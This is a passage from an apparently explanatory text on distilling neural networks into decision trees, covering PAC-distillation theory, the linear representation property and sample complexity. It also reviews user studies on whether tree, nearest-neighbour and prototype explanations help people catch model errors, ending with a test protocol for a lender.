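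Someone also has to check such assumptions. In testable learning, an algorithm may reject data that doesn't fit its assumption, but any tree it returns must be accurate. Lange and Qiao (2025) proved in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* that under this requirement, queries can give at most a polynomial speed-up over learning from the same number of labelled examples. For trees, the method in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* includes the check, but its running time again has log *s* in the exponent instead of log log *s*.

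Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the result to be a tree. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes polynomial-time methods for learning functions that have small trees. These methods use ordinary queries and equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete model and is either told that it is correct or given an input on which it is wrong. But the methods return other kinds of formula, which may be no easier to read than the network.

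### Reading the tree from inside the network

All these algorithms treat the teacher as a box that answers questions. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks what we could gain by looking inside. The paper defines PAC-distillation, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm receives the complete teacher *f* and a random sample *S* of inputs from an unknown distribution *D*. It must return a student *g* from a chosen class, such as trees up to a certain size, with

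$$\Pr_{S}\Bigl[\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,g(x)\neq f(x)\,]\le\varepsilon\Bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

This must hold for every teacher in a given class and for every distribution. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the student must have at least 99% fidelity, and the algorithm may miss this on at most 5% of samples. In ordinary PAC learning, the algorithm sees only the labels of the sampled inputs. Distillation is never harder than this, because a distillation algorithm can use the teacher to compute those labels.

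We can imitate some simple teachers using queries alone. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no features but depends on only five of them. Starting from two inputs with different outputs, we can change half of the features in which they differ, see whether the output changes, and keep halving. This finds one relevant feature in about seven queries. Once we know all five, 32 queries give the output for every combination of their values. By contrast, researchers conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations.

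For trees, Boix-Adserà makes a further assumption about the network, the linear representation property. Let φ(*x*) be the list of all the network's internal activations for input *x*. Each path from the root of a tree, whether or not it reaches a leaf, corresponds to a set *S* of conditions, and AND_S(*x*) is 1 if the input meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The property holds if each such path has a list of weights *w*_S with

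$$w_S\cdot\varphi(x)=\mathrm{AND}_S(x)\ \text{ for every } x,\qquad \lVert w_S\rVert\le\tau.$$

In the lending tree, for example, some weighted sum of the activations would have to equal 1 exactly when an applicant's debt is above 25,000 and their income is at most 54,000. The method needs the limit τ on the size of the weights. Boix-Adserà proves that a network with bounded activations can represent only a limited number of these conjunctions with small weights, so most wrong candidates fail the test.

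The algorithm first collects plausible paths and then assembles them into a tree:

1. Start with the empty path, which every input follows.
2. Extend each path on the list by one more condition, trying both values of every feature not yet on it.
3. For each extended path, fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts which inputs meet its conditions. Researchers call this a linear probe. Keep the path if small weights give a low error, and discard it otherwise.
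4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum depth.
5. For each path on the list, estimate the share of inputs that follow it and get the teacher's label 1, minus the share that follow it and get 0.
6. Use dynamic programming to find the best tree that consists only of these paths.

Step 6 uses the score from step 5. Suppose 20% of all inputs follow a path and get the label 1, while 5% follow it and get 0. A leaf at the end of that path adds 0.15 to the tree's score if it predicts 1, and subtracts 0.15 if it predicts 0. The total score is the tree's rate of agreement with the teacher minus its rate of disagreement, so the highest-scoring tree has the highest fidelity.

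If the network computes a small tree and has the linear representation property, the running time is polynomial for uniform inputs. For other distributions, it can also grow with a power of 2ʳ, where *r* is the depth of the tree. This matters little at depth 5, where 2ʳ is 32, but at depth 20, 2ʳ is more than a million. The result doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because they cover functions whose descriptions don't help find the smallest tree, whereas a network with the linear representation property does contain information that helps.

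### Tests of the method

Boix-Adserà generated five random trees at each depth from 2 to 5, with 100 yes-or-no features, and trained a network to imitate each one. The distillation algorithm then tried to recover the trees from the networks. To save time, it kept only a fixed number of the best paths at each depth. The table gives the smallest setting at which all five trees reached 100% accuracy after rounding. At depth 5, no tested setting achieved this, so the last row gives the largest.

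| Depth | Possible paths | Paths kept per level | Average paths probed | Accuracy of the five trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,001 | 10 | 2,141 | all 100% |
| 3 | 1.3 million | 50 | 18,341 | all 100% |
| 4 | 64 million | 200 | 93,519 | all 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 billion | 1,000 | 539,362 | four 100%, one 97% |

At depth 5, the algorithm probed only about one in 4,600 of the possible paths. Keeping too few made the results much worse, and accuracy was between 69% and 81% when it kept ten per level at that depth.

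The experiment shows that networks can develop the linear representation property without anyone building it in. But each network had learned from a small random tree, so a small exact copy was known to exist. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that a network trained on customer records or photographs may not have one. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) applies the same strategy to language models, but its students are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many small networks for each input and are much harder to read than a tree.

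### How many examples distillation needs

If we ignore computing time, distillation can need remarkably few examples. Boix-Adserà calls it perfect when some algorithm can achieve any ε and δ above zero without enlarging the class of students. In that case, provided the possible inputs can be listed one after another,

$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

examples are enough, however complicated the teacher and the students are. For 99% fidelity with 95% confidence, the formula gives 300, the same number as in the earlier fidelity check.

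The proof uses larger and larger finite sets of inputs that eventually cover every input. When distillation is perfect, each set has a student that matches the teacher on every input in it. The algorithm picks the smallest set that contains all the examples and returns that set's student, which can be wrong only on inputs outside the set. If more than a share ε of real inputs were outside the set, the chance that all *N* examples fell inside it would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than δ for the *N* given by the formula.

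If the number of possible inputs is finite, perfect distillation requires the class to contain an exact copy of each teacher, and no examples are needed. For parity on 20 switches, the class of trees with up to 1,048,576 leaves meets this condition, but the class with up to 1,000 leaves does not. The formula doesn't reduce the size of the tree or the time needed to find it.

The guarantee also fails if the permitted size has to grow as the error shrinks. This happens with the staircase, where no single limit on the number of leaves allows every level of accuracy. In the most extreme case, the class contains only students that are always wrong, so no number of examples can produce an accurate one.

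When no student is good enough, we may still want the best one, a goal known as agnostic distillation. This can take far more data, even with full knowledge of the teacher. Boix-Adserà proves this with a teacher that always outputs 0. The inputs come in *m* pairs, and each student wrongly outputs 1 on exactly one input of every pair. The best student errs on the rarer input of each pair. Knowing the teacher doesn't help determine which input is rarer, so the algorithm has to estimate this from the sample.

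In this example, reliably coming within ε of the best student takes at least *m*/(20,000ε²) examples. For about a million possible inputs and ε = 0.01, that is more than 262,000, compared with 300 in the perfect case. A lender that wants a short, imperfect tree may face a milder version of this problem, because it must decide which applicants it will let the tree get wrong. Boix-Adserà also cites research showing that getting the same student from different samples takes a lot of data in practice.

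Queries to the teacher must be counted separately. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) worked out how many are needed to find which leaf each of *N* known cases belongs to. If every leaf has its own label and the number of leaves is fixed, the number of queries grows only like *d* + log *N*, where *d* is the number of features. But if the leaves share only two labels, it can grow in proportion to *N*.

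Suppose a teacher refuses only applicants with incomes between 30,100 and 30,200, and a single customer falls in that range. If low, middle and high incomes had three different labels, the lender could query the two ends, see that the labels differ and find the boundaries by repeatedly halving the range between them. With only "approve" and "refuse", both ends are labelled "approve", so the lender can't tell that there is an exception in between and might have to query nearly every customer to find it.

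### What access to the internals cannot change

Access to a network's internals can make the search for a small tree fast if the network represents the tree's steps in a readable way, but it can't make the tree smaller. We fully understand the parity network, including what each hidden unit does, yet an exact tree for 20 switches still needs more than a million leaves.

Le and Weber (2026) give a more practical example in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*. Given a map of the roads between towns, the task is to decide whether one can get from the first town to the last using at most two roads. They prove that no decision tree of polynomial size can do this.

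The reason is similar to the one for parity. Suppose there are 20 towns in between and no direct road. Consider the maps in which each of these towns has a road to exactly one of the two end towns. The answer is "no" for all 2²⁰ such maps. To answer correctly, the tree must check the missing road for every town in between. Any two of these maps differ in at least one missing road, so they must reach different leaves. The tree therefore needs at least 2²⁰ leaves, although the rule is easy to state.

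Le and Weber's solution is a different type of student, which applies small decision trees repeatedly at every town, each time using the results from neighbouring towns. They prove that an extension of Boix-Adserà's algorithm can find these trees if the teacher represents the steps of the repeated calculation linearly. The running time is exponential in the number of towns, so the guarantee is useful only for small maps.

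Their experiments, with six towns and six rounds, were less successful than Boix-Adserà's. The simplified algorithm they tested answered correctly on 63% to 91% of inputs, compared with 79% to 100% for the teachers. For the shallowest trees, accuracy was only 76% even when the algorithm probed every candidate path, so missing candidates can't explain that result. The student is also harder to follow than a single tree, because one answer can involve 36 uses of the small trees.

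Before trying to extract a tree from a network's internals, a lender can check whether a suitable one is likely to exist by labelling a large sample with the teacher and running an exact search for the best tree of a readable size. If even that tree has low fidelity, access to the weights will not help, and the lender needs better features, another kind of student or a simpler teacher. If the exact search finds a good tree where greedy growing did not, the lender can use that tree as its student without extracting one from the network.

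## Testing whether people can use the explanations

A decision tree small enough to print, or a short list of the neighbours behind a prediction, may still be useless to the person who receives it. Testing this requires experiments with people. Most experiments so far have used photographs or very small trees, and their results depend heavily on the task participants were given.

### What to measure

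Researchers use four main measures of whether an explanation helps:

| Measure | What participants do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Work out what the model will output | More correct answers than without the explanation |
| Detecting errors | Judge whether the model's output is right | Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones |
| Joint accuracy | Make the decision with the model's help | Better decisions than the person or the model alone |
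| Appropriate reliance | Decide alone, then again with the model's help | Following the model only when it is right |

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the first measure. Participants saw graphs with a heat map over the part that supposedly mattered, and guessed which of two labels the model would give. They received feedback during training but not during the test. To test how much incorrect explanations harm understanding, the study varied how much of the part that really mattered was covered by the heat map, using overlaps of 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% for different groups.

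*ReShap* (2026) applies the measure to a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Fifty people saw the tree and a situation from the game, and had to work out the tree's next move. The study recorded accuracy, response time and trust separately. Each person answered only four questions. Because everyone had the tree, the study tests whether people can read it, but not whether it helps them more than watching the game would.

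*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) tested whether people could detect errors, but it planted clues in the explanations. When a digital assistant gave bad advice, the highlighted path through its decision tree included an irrelevant fact, such as rush-hour traffic. Real errors rarely come with such a clue. For example, a lending tree that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower checks debt and income, just as it does when its decision is right.

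People can value explanations that they cannot use well. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Yet the same participants often could not use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

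### Reading a decision tree

People make few mistakes when they follow a path through a small tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested 69 students, researchers and other computing specialists, 52 of whom completed the whole survey. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles.

| Task | Correct answers |
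|---|---|
| Find the tree's label for an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
| Say which features must change to get a given other label | 87.7% |
| Find an unusual property of some animals in a class | 72.8% |

The third task is closest to what a refused applicant wants to know, and people made five times as many errors on it as on the first. A lender should therefore calculate the counterfactual for applicants instead of expecting them to find it in the tree. On the hardest task, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. The students had all taken a course that covered data mining, so ordinary applicants might do worse.

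The depth of the leaf that people needed to find had the clearest effect on their speed. In the first task, a deeper leaf significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on errors. In the other tasks, errors tended to rise with depth, though not significantly. The total number of leaves had a weaker effect on speed, but it correlated strongly with how difficult people said a tree was (0.97 across 11 trees). A large tree can therefore look difficult even when the path to a particular answer is short. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top of the tree.

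Wording had a larger effect than any of these properties. People were slower and made more errors when a statement contained a negation, so "debt is at most 25,000" is better than "debt is not above 25,000". The deepest tree had seven levels, so these results don't show how people would cope with a path of 48 tests.

The same rules may also be easier to read in another format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared binary trees, two kinds of rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the label for each. The participants, business students who had never used any of these formats, answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and preferred them. A lender can turn a tree into a table without changing the model by giving each leaf its own row,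 as in the earlier table of the lending tree's three paths.

### Neighbours and the model's mistakes

To detect an error from a list of neighbours, people have to notice that the new case doesn't belong among them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 people in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Each person saw 30 test photographs with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some groups also saw either a heat map of the important pixels or the three most similar training images with the predicted label. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

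| Shown with the label and confidence | General images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Compared with showing no explanation, showing neighbours raised people's accuracy on general images by about half a standard deviation and lowered it on dogs by about 0.4 standard deviations. Most people can see that a bee-eater lacks a lorikeet's blue and orange pattern. But when the network confused two similar dog breeds, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, which made the wrong label more convincing.

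These averages give errors far more weight than they would have in practice. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the images in the pool, half of those because the researchers altered the pixels to fool it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often each kind occurs. On dogs, people shown nearest neighbours then made 82.9% correct decisions, more than any other group and more than the 81.1% achieved by an automatic rule that accepted every label above a set confidence.

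Those neighbours were post-hoc explanations, because the network did not use them to make its predictions. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested neighbours whose votes determined the prediction. One group of participants used a *k*-NN model that took a vote among the 20 nearest training images, using a network's embeddings. They saw up to five of the images that had voted for the winning label, and the label's share of the 20 votes. A second group used a model that compared small patches of the images before the vote, and saw boxes around the matching parts. A third group saw an ordinary network's predictions without an explanation.

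The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each type of explanation on each dataset. The table shows the results for bird species. The test used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The last row shows the results recalculated for a model that is right 85% of the time, which is close to these models' real accuracy.

| | No explanation | Voters | Voters with matching parts marked |
|---|---|---|---|
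| Right predictions accepted | 89.9% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 41.2% | 33.2% | 53.5% |
| Correct decisions, half the predictions wrong | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.7% |
| Correct decisions, 15% of the predictions wrong | 82.6% | 86.8% | 81.1% |

Seeing the voters made people accept more predictions, both right and wrong. These effects almost cancelled out, so the overall test score barely changed. Over 1,000 decisions with a model that is 85% accurate, people who saw the voters would reject about 54 fewer right predictions and accept 12 more wrong ones. Showing the voters is therefore worthwhile unless accepting a wrong prediction is more than about four and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. Marking the matching parts makes people reject more predictions of both kinds. The best display therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake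 is.

The recalculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer. The groups also saw different images, because each model made its own predictions. Some of the differences between groups may therefore be due to the images. On general images, people who saw the voters decided correctly 75.8% of the time, and those who saw no explanation did so 81.6% of the time. This is the reverse of the 2021 result, and Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that the different images may have contributed.

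Studies using handwritten digits also found that neighbours make errors more believable. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that participants judged a network's misclassifications to be more correct when they saw similar examples. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect from three studies of the same kind of system. The examples did not increase trust in the system as a whole, and that trust fell once the error rate reached about 3%. A survey of trust could therefore find no effect even when examples lead people to excuse individual mistakes.

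### Showing how the model did on the neighbours

People may find errors more easily if they can see whether the model was right about the neighbours. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested such a display with 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with the model's predictions. For half of the cases, they also saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw the two nearest training examples, with their true labels and the model's predictions for them.

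| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With feature contributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Participants did better with neighbours than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. Copying the neighbours' labels would not have achieved this, since it would have given 63% and 60%. In interviews and comments during the task, many participants said they distrusted the model when it had been wrong about similar people.

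The published counts support this account. Across both tasks, participants made 78 decisions in which they saw neighbours and the model was wrong. They correctly overruled it in 20 of the 23 cases where it had also been wrong about both neighbours, but in only 14 of the other 55. The model was never wrong about both neighbours when it was right about the new case, so this warning sign caused no false alarms, though it might be less reliable with other data. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as exploratory. The gain over participants alone was significant for professions (*p* = 0.04) but only marginal for income (*p* = 0.07).

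The same warning is easy to add to a *k*-NN model. The lender removes each voter from the stored data, predicts that person's label from the remaining borrowers, and prints whether the prediction was right. In the original units, the new applicant's voters are borrowers 3, 6 and 4. The model predicts the first two labels correctly but wrongly predicts that borrower 4 defaulted. A loan officer who saw this would have reason to look more closely at the application.

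### Prototypes

Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two prototype networks that compare parts of images instead of whole photographs. The tests used birds and were part of a larger project with 950 participants, 50 in each experiment. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw four predictions with explanations and tried to pick the right prediction.

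| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people believed | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right choice among four (25% by guessing) | 54.5% | 33.8% |

ProtoTree's users believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. They understood decision trees well enough to answer 86.5% of questions about a simple example correctly, but they probably had trouble judging similarity. Their ratings of how similar two image parts were had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores. Hoffmann and colleagues had found individual cases of this mismatch in ProtoPNet, and here it occurred with unaltered photographs.

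The experiments simplified both models. Participants saw ProtoTree's path up to the last two tests and then had to make those decisions themselves, because the full tree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the display did not follow the models' own procedure, because it separated the prototypes by species and hid their scores. Showing the scores might help people do better, but it would also give them more to read.

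### Did the experiments test faithful explanations?

Su and colleagues cite three studies in which people preferred other explanations to examples, by Binns and colleagues (2018), Dodge and colleagues (2019) and Wang and Yin (2021), but say that none of the example-based systems in them gave faithful explanations. Chen and colleagues, who found the opposite, report that Wang and Yin found examples less effective than feature contributions at encouraging appropriate reliance. They point out that such studies differ in their tasks, their data and how they choose the examples.

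Su and colleagues' objection also applies to many of the more favourable results. Chen and colleagues used random forests and found the neighbours with a separate search by straight-line distance. The network in the 2021 study of dogs and general images did not use neighbours to make its predictions either. Neither the benefits in those experiments nor the preferences in the three earlier studies are therefore evidence for or against faithful examples.

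The 2022 bird experiment is a better test, because the images shown had voted on the prediction. People caught fewer errors with these images than without an explanation, so the result does not support the idea that faithfulness alone solves the problem. However, the explanation never included an image that had voted for another label, and participants learned about those votes only from a percentage. Prototype networks do use their prototypes to make predictions, but the experiments on them also showed participants only part of the calculation.

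None of these experiments showed people all the neighbours that voted on a prediction, so they don't settle how well a fully faithful example-based explanation works. A person who sees three similar photographs will react the same way whether or not those photographs were among the voters. Faithful examples can therefore help people detect errors only if they contain evidence that post-hoc examples lack, such as the votes against the prediction, and if people notice that evidence.

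### A test protocol

A lender could use the following test to find out whether its loan officers make better decisions when they see the neighbours or the path. It combines the most useful parts of the experiments above and avoids some of their problems.

1. **Choose the real task.** Loan officers should decide whether to accept the model's prediction. To test an explanation for applicants, ask them instead whether a particular change in income or debt would change the decision.
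2. **Select the cases.** Use past loans with known outcomes that the model did not learn from. Draw 15 cases at random from those it gets right and 15 from those it gets wrong. Don't pick cases because their explanations look clear.
3. **Set up the comparison.** Assign officers at random to two groups. Both see the same cases, predictions and confidence scores, but only one sees the explanations. Have a third group decide the cases without the model, to measure what people can do alone.
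4. **Check whether the content matters.** If the budget allows, give a fourth group randomly chosen borrowers with the predicted label instead of the nearest ones. If this group does equally well, the similarity of the neighbours is not what helped.
5. **Recruit people like the eventual users.** Their knowledge can change the result, as the dog breeds suggest. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) offers a way to study this directly, by testing the same people on familiar digits and on digits from the Indian script Kannada. Give everyone practice cases with feedback, then withhold feedback during the test.
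6. **Recruit enough of them.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16/*d*² people. That is 64 for half a standard deviation, roughly the effect of neighbours on general images, and 256 for a quarter.
7. **Report two rates.** Calculate for each officer the share of right predictions accepted, *A*, and the share of wrong predictions rejected, *R*. Average each over the group and give the uncertainty. Report response times and preferences separately.

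The lender can then estimate how many decisions would be correct in everyday use. If the model is right in a share *a* of real cases, the expected accuracy is

$$aA+(1-a)R.$$

The lender should compare this with *a*, the accuracy of accepting every prediction, and with the accuracy of the officers who worked alone. It should also count bad loans and wrongful refusals separately, because they have different costs. Before the test, it should write down what result would justify showing the explanations, so that it doesn't adopt them just because officers like them, even if they don't help officers catch errors.
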